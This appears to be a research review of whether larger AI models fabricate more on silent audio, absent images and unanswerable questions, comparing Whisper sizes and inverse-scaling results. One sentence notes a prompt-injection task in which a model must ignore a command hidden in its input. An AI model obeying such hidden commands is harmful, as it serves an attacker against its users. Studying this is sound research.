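# Do larger AI models get worse at recognizing that there is nothing to report?

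## What "nothing to report" means and how scale is measured

Speech recognizers, image-reading models and chatbots all turn some input into text. Sometimes the input lacks what the model needs, because nobody speaks in the recording, the photograph never arrived, or the question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. The right output is then an empty transcript or a sentence that points out the gap. Many models write fluent, specific content instead. Researchers call this "hallucination", a general term for output that neither the input nor the facts support. Models have grown from millions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to hundreds of billions, and most of their skills have improved with size. It is harder to say whether they have become better at recognizing these cases, partly because "nothing to report" covers several situations and "larger" covers several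 changes.

### Three kinds of case

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper on 42 clips of room tone, the faint noise a microphone picks up in a room where nobody is talking. The large-v3 version produced words for 61.9% of the clips and some output, even if only a full stop, for all of them.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on questions about pictures without giving them the pictures. Its question set, Phantom-0, covers 20 categories of medical, scientific, technical and everyday images. The models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The same thing can happen by accident if a user's skin photograph fails to upload and the chatbot still diagnoses melanoma.

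The third case is a maths problem. In a ten-question contest, a right answer earns 5 points and a wrong one loses 2. Olivia answers every question and scores 29. If *c* is the number she got right, then 5*c* − 2(10 − *c*) = 29, so *c* = 7. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the problem to say only that right answers "add points" and wrong ones "subtract points", with no amounts. If a right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 7, Olivia got nine right. If the values are 12 and 1, she got three right. The text gives no reason to prefer either answer. The model response printed in the paper uses invented point values to reach a number.

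The room tone is an *empty input*, which is the expected kind of input but has no relevant content, like silence, noise without speech or a black image. The absent picture is a *missing input*, which the prompt refers to but nobody supplied. Olivia's score is the subject of an *unanswerable question*, which cannot be answered from the available information or, in some cases, from any information.

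When audio contains no speech, a speech recognizer can still do its normal task correctly by returning an empty transcript. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore counts any text produced from non-speech audio as hallucination. Word error rate, the standard score for recognizers, cannot measure this because it divides the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words by the number of words in the reference transcript, which is zero for silence. Researchers instead count the clips that produce output. Large-v3's rate on room tone is 61.9% or 100%, depending on whether a lone full stop counts as output.

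With a missing image or an unsolvable problem, the model has to comment on the request instead of doing the task. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines exactly when this applies in maths. A problem has a missing premise if its premises do not logically yield exactly one answer, but would if one removed premise were restored. Such a problem can be clearly worded. In an example from *QuestBench* (2025), Janet had some eggs and ate one. The sentence has only one reading, but the number left depends on how many she had at first, which is not given. An ambiguous question, by contrast, has several readings.

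Questions can be unanswerable for reasons other than a missing premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 35,000 unanswerable questions into six overlapping groups: nobody knows the answer, the question assumes something false, the answer may have changed since the model was trained, the answer depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a necessary detail, or the asker's intent is unclear.

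There is little reason to expect a model that handles one kind of case to handle the rest. A model can detect silence from the audio signal alone, but it can detect a missing premise only by working out what the answer depends on. Performance also varies within a single kind. In Fan and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, declined 98.3% of problems whose final question belonged to a different story, 44.0% of grade-school problems that lacked one number, and 15.4% of competition problems that lacked a condition. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models scored near-perfectly on one set of unanswerable questions and almost zero on a set of medical ones. Training does not remove the unevenness either. The recipe in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) stopped ten base models from describing blank images, but some fabrication remained when the image was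 wrong but came from the same domain as the right one.

### Two errors

A model can make two kinds of error. A fabrication is substantive content given when the input is empty or missing, or the question is unanswerable. A false abstention is declining to answer when the input is valid and the question has an answer. A test that counts only fabrications favors models that abstain too often. For example, a program that always returns an empty transcript would make no errors on recordings of room tone, which contain no speech, but would be useless for transcribing conversations.

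A partial version of that program exists. The Malaysian group Mesolitica retrained Whisper turbo, a smaller version of large-v3, on a mix that included audio without speech. In Zolkepli's tests, the retrained model wrote words on 16.7% of the room-tone clips, against 59.5% for the original turbo. But it also recovered only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, against 68.0% for the original. Part of that drop may have occurred because the retraining focused on Malay, while the phrases span 83 languages. Still, Zolkepli's interpretation is that retraining made the model less likely to write words for any audio and did not teach it to distinguish speech from silence.

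*Discrimination* is how well a model's behaviour separates empty inputs from valid ones, as distinct from how ready the model is to answer at all. Measuring it takes two rates, one for each kind of input. Fan and colleagues gave models the same grade-school problems with and without a needed number. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, declined 46.9% of the incomplete problems and 0.5% of the complete ones. A program that replied "information is missing" to a random half of all the problems would decline slightly more of the incomplete ones, but it would show no discrimination because it would also decline half of the complete ones. Signal detection theory turns such a pair of rates into one number. Kirichenko and colleagues report a related pair, recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains) and precision (the share of its abstentions that were appropriate). They concentrate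 on recall because precision was generally high for the models they tested.

Between a plain answer and a plain refusal lies a middle ground, and studies draw the line through it in different places. Tong and colleagues sort responses into five types and score them from 0 to 100:

| Response to a problem with a missing premise | Score |
|---|---|
| Invents the missing fact and gives an answer without comment | 0 |
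| Gives an answer but admits to an assumption | 25 |
| Declines to answer | 50 |
| Answers with a formula that leaves the unknown as a variable | 75 |
| Asks for the missing fact | 100 |

Studies score stated assumptions differently, so a fabrication rate means little outside its own study. Comparisons between models scored under the same rule are safer. For example, suppose a model writes "assuming 5 points for a right answer and 2 off for a wrong one, Olivia got seven". Tong and colleagues penalize such an answer heavily. Fan and colleagues would not count it as abstaining, since the model neither declines nor asks for the missing values. Asadi and colleagues count a description of an absent picture as a "mirage" only if the model does not say it is making an assumption, so they would not count an equally candid answer about a picture.

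### What "larger" can mean

Scale, without further qualification, means the number of parameters, but researchers do not always use it that way. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) calls a model larger if it took more computation to train, whether because it has more parameters or because it was trained on more data. The two measures can rank models differently. DeepMind's Gopher has four times as many parameters as its Chinchilla (280 billion versus 70 billion), but *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists slightly less training computation for Gopher, at 546 zettaFLOPs versus 563 (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations).

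Separating the effect of model size from the effect of training data requires training models of several sizes on the same text and saving copies along the way. The Pythia models were trained this way, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested these models at eight points during training, using twelve tasks on which earlier work had found that larger models do worse. On five of the tasks, accuracy fell as training went on, and it fell faster in the larger models. So more training data can lower accuracy at a fixed model size, and how much it does so can depend on that size.

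A model's generation is separate from its size. Whisper large-v2 and large-v3 both have 1.55 billion parameters, but in Zolkepli's test large-v2 wrote words on 85.7% of the room-tone clips (36 clips) and large-v3 on 61.9% (26 clips). The sample is modest, but size cannot explain the difference. But Asadi and colleagues saw higher average mirage rates in some of the newest chatbots than in their predecessors. Companies rarely publish the sizes of such models, so comparing them does not support definite conclusions about scale.

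Another measure of scale is reasoning length, the amount of text a model writes to itself before it answers. Researchers can vary it without changing the model's parameters. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off the reasoning of one open model, s1.1, at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning raised its accuracy on solvable maths and science questions, while its recall on the unanswerable ones stayed flat or dropped. Comparing a small chat model with a big reasoning model changes both parameter count and reasoning length.

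For these reasons, comparisons within a model family are better evidence than comparisons across families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer released together, with broadly similar design and training. Models from different companies also differ in data, architecture, tuning and often in their instructions about when to decline, and size may be the least important difference. McKenzie and colleagues warn that even measuring scale by compute can mislead across families, because developers choose different ratios of parameters to data.

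Models in the same family can still differ in more than size. Whisper turbo has four decoder layers (the part that writes the text), while large-v3 has thirty-two. Results can also depend on the test material. Whisper small fabricates less often than large-v3 on some noise collections and more often on others, according to *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). Training after the initial phase can also matter much more than size. Tong and colleagues put Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters through the same stages. After training on worked examples from their own data, the smaller model scored 22.81 on the 0–100 scale and the larger 29.20. After reinforcement learning (training by reward) on solvable problems only, the smaller scored 8.66 and the larger 5.29. With two sizes and 274 test questions, the change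 in which model scored higher may be noise, but the drop between stages is much bigger than either gap between sizes.

### Inverse scaling and its reversals

When larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones, the pattern is called *inverse scaling*. An early example was TruthfulQA, a 2022 set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, on which larger language models gave fewer true answers than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a later public contest to find more examples. Entrants submitted 99 datasets over two rounds, and the organizers ran them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude. Eleven datasets won third prizes. The organizers gave no second or grand prize, in part because many entries did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use.

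McKenzie and colleagues, who ran the contest, proposed four causes. The first is a strong prior, where the model repeats memorized text instead of following the prompt. When told to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", larger models are more likely to finish with "fonder". A strong prior is also a likely reason that speech recognizers produce text from silence. The second cause is unwanted imitation, where the model copies faults in human writing, such as common errors of logic. The third is a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. Asked what a beagle is *not* a type of, a mid-sized model completes the familiar fact and picks "dog", while a small one guesses. The fourth is misleading examples in the prompt, where the sample answers are all correct but also all fit a wrong rule.

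Before the organizers' full paper came out, Wei and colleagues ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and more than four times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six it was *U-shaped*, falling and then recovering, and on one it improved throughout. Wei and colleagues speculate that distractors explain the U shape, because a large enough model can do the easy task and also recognize that it is the wrong one. But the recovery was often partial. On several of the six tasks, the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest, which was trained on only 40 billion tokens, and that makes the small-model end of the curve harder to interpret. The contest's prompt injection task, in which the model must ignore a command hidden in its input, showed the opposite pattern,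 with performance first improving with scale and then declining.

Every prompt in the eleven tasks was complete and had a right answer, so none tested an empty input, a missing input or an unanswerable question. The scoring also didn't allow for abstention, because ten tasks compared the probabilities that a model assigned to a fixed list of options, and the prompt injection task measured the probability of one set continuation. The closest earlier finding that McKenzie and colleagues review is that larger models showed more social bias on questions whose context leaves the answer open. That finding covers which way the answers leaned and doesn't include how often models declined to answer.

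The nearest prize task is Into the Unknown. In one item, Eric buys everything for fish tacos but then makes grilled fish. The model must pick the fact that would help explain why: that he had all the ingredients, which is already in the story, or that a guest has a gluten allergy. Accuracy fell with scale in most families, and every family ended below chance except two versions of GPT-4, which did well. PaLM also got worse with size, up to its largest model, but its accuracy rose with size when Wei and colleagues added one example with step-by-step reasoning to the prompt. Michaelov and Bergen found no reliable effect of size in the Pythia models. The task does involve missing information, but the prompt makes the gap explicit and offers two ways to fill it, so a model can get every item right without noticing for itself that something is missing.

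## Theoretical reasons why scale could hurt or help

McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes of inverse scaling, and the strong prior is the one that applies most easily to empty inputs. A speech recognizer learns from recordings that nearly always contain speech, so it strongly expects words in each new clip. That expectation is part of its *language prior*, which is the text a model expects before it takes the audio, image or document into account. Bayes' rule, the formula for combining an expectation with evidence, shows when the prior outweighs the evidence.

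### Prior against evidence

Suppose training has made a recognizer 99% sure that any clip contains speech. It receives a clip of room tone, and the sound is 20 times likelier if nobody is talking than if somebody is. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is one division:

odds of speech, given the sound = prior odds of speech ÷ strength of the evidence for "no speech"

The prior odds of speech are 99 to 1. Evidence that favors no speech by a factor of 20 only lowers them to about 5 to 1, so the model still gives speech an 83% probability and writes something.

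A larger model may extract more evidence from the same sound. If its evidence for "no speech" is 500 to 1, the probability of speech falls to 17%, and an empty transcript becomes the more likely output. But if its prior probability of speech has also risen to 99.9%, the odds of speech are 999 to 500, or 67%. The effect of scale therefore depends on whether the prior odds or the strength of the evidence grows faster. Here the evidence grew 25-fold and the prior odds about tenfold, so the result is still better than the smaller model's 83%. The larger model would do worse than the smaller one only if its prior were above roughly 99.96%. However, a recognizer that always picks the more likely option would write words at either 67% or 83%, so counting fabrications would not reveal the improvement.

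Scale may not strengthen a model's prior expectation that a clip contains speech. That expectation comes from the mix of training recordings. If one in a hundred is silent, 99% is correct for that mix, and a larger model that fits the data better should settle near 99% and stay there. Scale is more likely to strengthen the model's expectation about which word comes next. Larger language models predict text better, and a recognizer that has already written "thank you for" can guess the next word with little help from the audio.

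In text models, researchers have found little sign that the prior hardens with scale. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) studied the simplest prior, the raw frequency of each token in the training text. It showed that a model's prediction is that frequency raised to a power λ, times a term that depends on the context. The prior has its full weight at λ = 1 and none at λ = 0. Across the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the size of λ fell roughly with the square of the width of the model's internal vectors, so larger models relied less on the prior. But λ was measured at least 250 tokens into coherent Wikipedia articles, where the context is rich. When the tokens were shuffled so that the context carried little information, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters stayed close to its prior throughout. Shuffled text is closer to an empty input, but a result from one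 model can't show a trend with size.

A model asked to flip a coin also has little to go on except its prior. Every model tested in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) favored heads, and in the Pythia family the strength of such biases hardly changed between 70 million and 12 billion parameters.

Speech recognition gives the argument more support. In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) attached text models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters to the same speech encoder, the part that turns sound into features. As the text model grew, word error rate on clean read speech fell from 6.58% to 5.79% and 4.69%, while the hallucination rate rose from 8.69% to 10.64% and 12.76%. When a simpler version of the smallest model invented words, its attention went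 overwhelmingly to the text already written and hardly at all to the audio.

However, that hallucination rate can't have been calculated with the formula printed in the paper, which divides the number of invented words by the number of words in the reference transcript. Invented words are a subset of insertions, so under that formula the smallest model's hallucination rate couldn't exceed its insertion rate of 0.74%, but the reported rate is higher. If the actual denominator was a count of errors, the rate could rise while the number of invented words held steady or fell.

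In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) blanked out chunks of real speech, which makes a recognizer rely on its prior in the gaps. The Granite-Speech models with 2 and 8 billion parameters share one encoder, and the larger model inserted more words (10,187 versus 7,689). Whisper large-v3 has a larger encoder and decoder than Whisper small, and it inserted fewer words (10,365 versus 51,797). Both results fit the division above. But 86% of Whisper small's insertions were repetition loops, a cruder failure than fluent invention. And on intact recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper's insertion rate went from 3.22% (small) to 1.53% (medium) to 9.62% (large-v3), so enlarging both the encoder and decoder doesn't reliably help.

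Shrinking the language side doesn't reliably help either. Despite its much smaller decoder, Whisper turbo did hardly better than large-v3 on Zolkepli's room tone.

Prior and evidence can also conflict in text. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models recommend walking, because short distances and walking go together in their training text. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong et al., 2026) proves that a common association can override the correct one even when the prompt contains the deciding fact. The proof assumes that the prompt does not shift the odds between the two associations. In the Bayes calculation, this means setting the strength of the evidence to 1, so the prior always determines the answer. The theorem therefore describes a model that fails to use the evidence, and it contains no term for model size.

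The calculation also treats transcription as a single decision in which all the evidence counts. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) found that a simple classifier can separate speech from non-speech using activations in Whisper's decoder, even though Whisper confidently transcribes both. A model can apparently contain evidence that doesn't control its output, and in that case a better encoder might not change the output.

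### What the training loss leaves open

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* attributes fabrication about images to the training objective. Given an image *V* and a question *Q*, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its loss is the average of −log *p*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), where *A* is the correct answer, so the loss is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability.

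The paper's first proposition compares two ideal models. One uses both the question and the image. The lowest loss it can reach is *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given both. The other ignores the image and can get down to *H*(*A* | *Q*), the uncertainty that remains given the question alone. Subtracting gives the price of ignoring the image:

*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*) = *I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*)

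The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes/no question. If the question alone leaves both answers equally likely, ignoring the image raises the loss by 1 bit per question. If the wording makes "yes" 90% likely, the increase is 0.47 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08 bits. With answers that predictable, a model can ignore every image and still have almost the best possible loss.

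This step is exact if the model is flexible enough to represent any pattern of answers, but it proves less than the paper's claim that the loss "cannot identify grounding". As long as the image adds any information, the model with the lowest loss uses it, and a model that ignores the image matches that loss only within some tolerance. The paper also acknowledges in an appendix that the result does not show that training produces a model that ignores images. It hypothesizes that such a model is a likely outcome because the language part is already heavily pretrained, so it predicts many answers and leaves the vision part little error to learn from.

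The accuracy a model loses by ignoring the image varies widely. Five models answered 4,751 questions with and without their images. The image raised average accuracy by about 1 percentage point on a set of medical exam questions and by 77 points on questions about scanned documents. These gains are not estimates of mutual information, but they suggest that the premise fits some kinds of question much better than others.

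The second proposition concerns inputs that never appear in training. If every training example has a valid image, the loss is an average over valid images only. Two models that agree on all valid images but disagree completely on black ones therefore have the same loss. The objective doesn't reward declining to answer when the image is black, and the model still has to output something. This follows from the definition of the loss, but it doesn't apply if the developer included blank or mismatched images in training.

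What the model outputs is a matter of assumption, and the paper introduces it with the word "Suppose". The model is supposed to answer as if it were averaging over the images that its training makes likely for the question:

*p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = ∫ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *p̂*(*v* | *q*) d*v*

Here *p̂*(*v* | *q*) is the model's learned guess at which images accompany such a question. If one kind of image dominates the average, the answer is close to the one the model would give for the likeliest image. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given a black image and asked where the colon was most prominent, it answered the upper right quadrant, as if it had been shown a typical scan. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that language models acquire rich knowledge of the visual world from text alone, which gives the model a basis for such a guess. But the model could have given the same answer by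 matching the question to a familiar form of words, with no implied image.

Neither equation includes model size, so any effect of scale has to come from something else. A larger model gets closer to the ideal loss and may gain the small reward for using the image. It also starts with a better text predictor, so the image improves its predictions less. Given a black image, it might guess more specifically what the missing picture showed, or it might reuse what people write when an attachment fails to arrive. The propositions don't indicate which of these effects to expect. In the paper's one comparison of model sizes, larger models fabricated less.

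More training on valid images had a clearer effect, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fabrication rate on blank and wrong images from 44.7% to 96.4%. The second proposition is compatible with this increase but doesn't predict it, because it doesn't specify how a model will behave on such inputs. More likely, a habit of answering learned on valid images carries over to inputs missing from the training data.

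### Partial knowledge

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article announcing a research paper of the same name, argues that small models have an advantage. A small model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know" to every question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge for each question whether it knows enough.

For example, suppose a test has 100 questions in Māori, and any model that knows some of the language misjudges whether it knows the answer one time in ten. A model that knows 50 answers fabricates 5 and wrongly declines 5. A model that knows 90 fabricates 1 and wrongly declines 9. A model that knows no Māori and declines every question fabricates none. Fabrications therefore rise and then fall as knowledge grows. If larger models also judge their own knowledge better, the fall is steeper.

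The paper itself, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, has no theorem that compares sizes. Its central result links writing to classifying. If a model's probabilities do a poor job of separating valid statements from plausible errors, the model will also generate errors, at a rate of at least

2 × (misclassification rate) − (a term for the ratio of valid to wrong responses) − (a term for miscalibration)

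Calibration means that the model's probabilities match how often things are true. The bound applies to models fresh from pretraining, before developers tune them to behave as assistants. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the minimum error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, and a larger model trained on the same data would do no better. For facts that follow a pattern, a more capable type of model helps. For example, a model that uses the whole sentence can tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", but a model that predicts each word from the previous two cannot.

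A model can always avoid the bound by giving up calibration and declining everything, and OpenAI adds that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. But a model that could easily decline may still guess. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, while the older o4-mini declined 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. Their accuracy was almost the same (22% and 24%), so they differed mostly in how readily they guessed. Kalai and colleagues blame such guessing on tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

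The Māori argument applies to questions that have an answer which the model may or may not have learned. It also applies to some questions that nobody can answer, since a model that has learned a little mathematics has to distinguish open problems from solved ones. It doesn't apply to silence or a black image, because there is no fact about the contents for the model to learn partially. The closest equivalent is a faint recording, in which a better recognizer picks up half a word where a weak one picks up nothing. The argument also doesn't apply to Olivia's contest score, where the difficulty is seeing that the stated facts are insufficient. Kalai and colleagues also explicitly exclude questions whose meaning depends on context outside the prompt, such as a question about "phones" from someone who means landlines.

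### Longer answers

Larger models may also lose points by writing too much. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with 70 billion or more, by 28.4 percentage points on average. Hakim then gave seven models these problems with a limit on answer length, such as 50 words for maths. The four larger models improved from 40.2% to 66.5% correct, while the three small ones lost 3.1 points. The larger models overtook the small ones on grade-school maths and science questions, but the limit slightly widened the gap on reading comprehension.

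Hakim concludes that long answers give larger models more room for mistakes. But part of the improvement from changing the prompt may be a selection effect. The experiment used only problems on which large models had done badly and small ones well, so almost any change of prompt would tend to raise the large models' scores and lower the small models' scores. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewording of the prompt, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from selection. Hakim does warn that the reported narrowing of the gap between large and small models is an upper bound, because the choice of large models favored those that overelaborate.

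All five benchmarks consist of problems with answers, so the study did not test empty inputs. Its explanation does not apply well to speech recognizers, which produce a transcript and have no commentary to trim. For chatbots, a length limit could help by leaving less room for invented detail, or hurt by discouraging the model from adding that the image is blank, which the user did not ask for.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports an experiment that suggests the loss of the remark matters more. An instruction to answer directly raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fabrication rate on blank images from 72.4% to 99.8%, whereas an instruction about evidence lowered it to 52.8%. The verbosity account would predict the reverse if it extended to empty inputs. However, "answer directly" discourages refusals as well as long replies, and the experiment covers only one 7-billion-parameter model.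 A fairer prompt would set a word limit and state that "the image is blank" is an acceptable answer.

The explanation that larger models fail more often because they write more is more plausible for unanswerable text questions, on which longer reasoning did not help the model that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. But they varied length within only one model, so it remains open whether length explains differences between larger and smaller models.

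### What each account predicts

| Account | Effect of size on fabrication | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Language prior | Rises if only the language side grows, falls if only the encoder improves | One encoder with text models of several sizes, on silence |
| Training loss and imputation | None from size alone; the rate depends on the training data | Several sizes on identical data, with and without blank images |
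| Partial knowledge | Rises, then falls, on factual questions; no effect on silence or black images | Sizes that range from no knowledge of a topic to nearly full knowledge |
| Verbosity | Rises when answers can be any length; the gap shrinks under a word limit | The same prompts with and without a limit that permits a short refusal |

In most released model families, the encoder and the language model grow together, so a fall in fabrication with size would not by itself refute the language-prior account. An increase in fabrication on pure silence would be more informative, because we would expect it only if the language prior strengthens faster than the evidence.

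## Size comparisons on audio without speech

Audio without speech seems the easiest place to test these accounts, because the correct transcript is empty whatever the size of the model. Few studies run models of different sizes on such audio. Most of the others use ordinary or damaged speech, where a recognizer can invent words but an empty transcript would be wrong. A model that invents few words when transcribing a conversation may still produce text for a recording of an empty room, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

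### How Whisper decodes and filters

Most of the evidence concerns Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Whisper cuts a recording into 30-second windows, pads anything shorter to that length, and turns each window into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. An encoder converts the spectrogram into features, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. The decoder is a language model with access to the audio, so the probability of each token depends on both the features and the text already written. The encoder and decoder have equal numbers of layers, from 4 each in the smallest model (39 million parameters) to 32 each in the largest (1.55 billion), so a change in model size changes both sides of the Bayes calculation at once.

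Text that the decoder writes without support from the audio depends on the transcripts it was trained on. Early versions of Whisper guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly, because many transcripts on the internet include them. OpenAI stopped this by briefly training the models on transcripts without speakers' names.

The training data also included windows without speech, although OpenAI sampled these less often than they occurred. For such a window, the model learned to predict a special no-speech marker. When Whisper is in use, the software reads off the probability of this marker but still has the decoder write a transcript. It then decides whether to keep the text, using two numbers:

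- The *no-speech probability* is the probability of the marker. The default threshold is 0.6.
- The *average log-probability* measures how confident the decoder was in its own words. It is the mean of the logarithms of the probabilities that the decoder gave to the tokens it wrote. The default threshold is −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%.

The software discards the text only if both the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1, so it keeps invented text that the decoder is confident in, however high the no-speech probability is. Suppose a window of room tone gets a no-speech probability of 0.9, and the decoder writes three tokens with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Their average log-probability is −0.23, so the software keeps the text. If the token probabilities were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, the average would be −1.24 and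 the software would discard the text.

Radford and colleagues combined the two numbers because the no-speech probability alone did not reliably identify windows without speech. Adding the filter lowered the average word error rate on seven collections of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%. They call the filter and their other decoding rules a workaround for the model's noisy predictions. One of those rules decodes a window again with more randomness if the text looks improbable or repetitive. That rule was switched off in the two studies of empty audio below, so the model decoded each clip only once.

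### Whisper small against large-v3

The largest comparison of model sizes on non-speech audio comes from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. It covers Whisper small (244 million parameters) and large-v3 (1.55 billion). The study split its clips into training and test sets because it mainly aimed to find and suppress signs of hallucination in Whisper's internal activations. Neither model learned to transcribe from these clips, so both sets can be used to compare sizes.

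| Audio | Clips | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K (city sounds), test | 8,732 | 67.0% | 95.2% |
| WHAM!, test | 8,000 | 66.9% | 92.0% |
| WHAM!, training | 20,000 | 68.9% | 93.1% |
| FSD50k (assorted sounds), test | 10,231 | 81.9% | 75.0% |
| FSD50k, training | 40,966 | 80.6% | 69.0% |
| MUSAN (noise), training | 930 | 79.2% | 63.1% |
| All test clips | 26,963 | 72.6% | 86.9% |
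| All training clips | 61,896 | 76.8% | 76.7% |

The larger model's rate is much higher on two collections and clearly lower on the other two. Sampling error can't explain the reversal, since the gaps on WHAM! and FSD50k have the same direction and similar sizes in both parts. Stray speech in FSD50k doesn't explain it either, since large-v3 still has a lower rate than small (73.6% against 80.8%) without the test clips labeled as speech, music or human sounds.

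The pooled rates therefore depend mostly on the mix of clips. Whisper small is 14 points better on the pooled test clips, 38% of which come from FSD50k, but the two models are level on the pooled training clips, 66% of which come from FSD50k. The test total alone would suggest that scale makes Whisper worse at recognizing silence, while the training total alone would suggest that scale makes no difference.

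The rates also measure something narrower than fabrication. The study counts a clip as a hallucination if Whisper's filter would keep the text, meaning that the no-speech probability is below 0.6 or the average log-probability is above −1. This rule doesn't depend on what the text says, so in principle even an empty transcript would count if the model was confident in it. At a rate of 67%, the filter would have caught the other 33% of clips, but we can't tell how many of those the decoder had left blank. With the filter off, all three OpenAI models that Zolkepli tested produced some output on every clip without speech, so that number may well be zero.

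That matters for a size comparison because invented text can get past the filter in two ways. The model may fail to recognize the absence of speech and give too low a no-speech probability, or it may give a suitably high one but also assign high probability to a stock phrase. A larger decoder that is better at predicting how "thank you for" continues would fail more often in the second way, even if its no-speech probabilities were just as good. This could explain some of large-v3's poor results on city sounds and background noise. It doesn't explain the results on the other two collections, and the published rates don't separate the two kinds of failure.

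Using the same thresholds for both models also complicates the comparison, because a cutoff of 0.6 may be strict for one model and lenient for the other if one tends to assign higher probabilities. To compare how well the models separate speech from non-speech, one would set each model's thresholds so that its filter discards the same share of real speech, say 1%, and then count the non-speech clips that get through. Large-v3 transcribes clean read speech better than small, with a word error rate of 2.11% against 3.50%, but this is little evidence of how strict its filter is.

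### Different data under the same name

These two models also differ in training data and input, as well as size. Whisper small was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. According to OpenAI's model card for *whisper-large-v3*, the larger model was trained on 1 million hours of broadly similar data plus 4 million hours of audio that an earlier model, large-v2, had transcribed. Its input spectrogram is also finer, with 128 frequency bands instead of 80.

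Large-v2 wrote the transcripts for four-fifths of large-v3's training audio. For the original Whisper models, OpenAI had built filters to remove machine-made transcripts. The change could matter a good deal, because large-v2 produced words for 98.8% of the clips of non-speech sound in Zolkepli's tests. If some invented words remained in the training transcripts, large-v3 learned from them to transcribe noise as words. The model card doesn't mention a step for removing them and gives no count of how many there were.

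OpenAI hypothesizes that Whisper hallucinates because the models combine predicting the next word with transcribing the audio. This is a brief version of the language-prior account, and it does not involve model size.

The tiny, base, small, medium and original large Whisper models were all trained on the same 680,000 hours of audio, and anyone can download them. Running all five on the noise collections above and directly counting the text they produce would remove the difference in training data. The test still couldn't separate the effect of encoder size from that of decoder size, because the two grow together.

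### Cutting the decoder from 32 layers to 4

Comparing Whisper turbo with large-v3 comes closer to changing the decoder alone. *whisper large v3 turbo* reports that OpenAI removed most of large-v3's decoder layers and trained the remaining model further, leaving the design otherwise unchanged. If Whisper produces text during silence because its decoder is a strong language model, turbo should do so less.

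Zolkepli ran both models and the older large-v2 with Whisper's filter off and the most probable token selected at each step. The first three rows show the number of clips on which the model wrote words. The last row shows the number of spoken phrases it transcribed correctly, so higher is better.

| Test | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
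| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other non-speech sound | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 6,267 | 63.6% | 69.8% | 68.0% |

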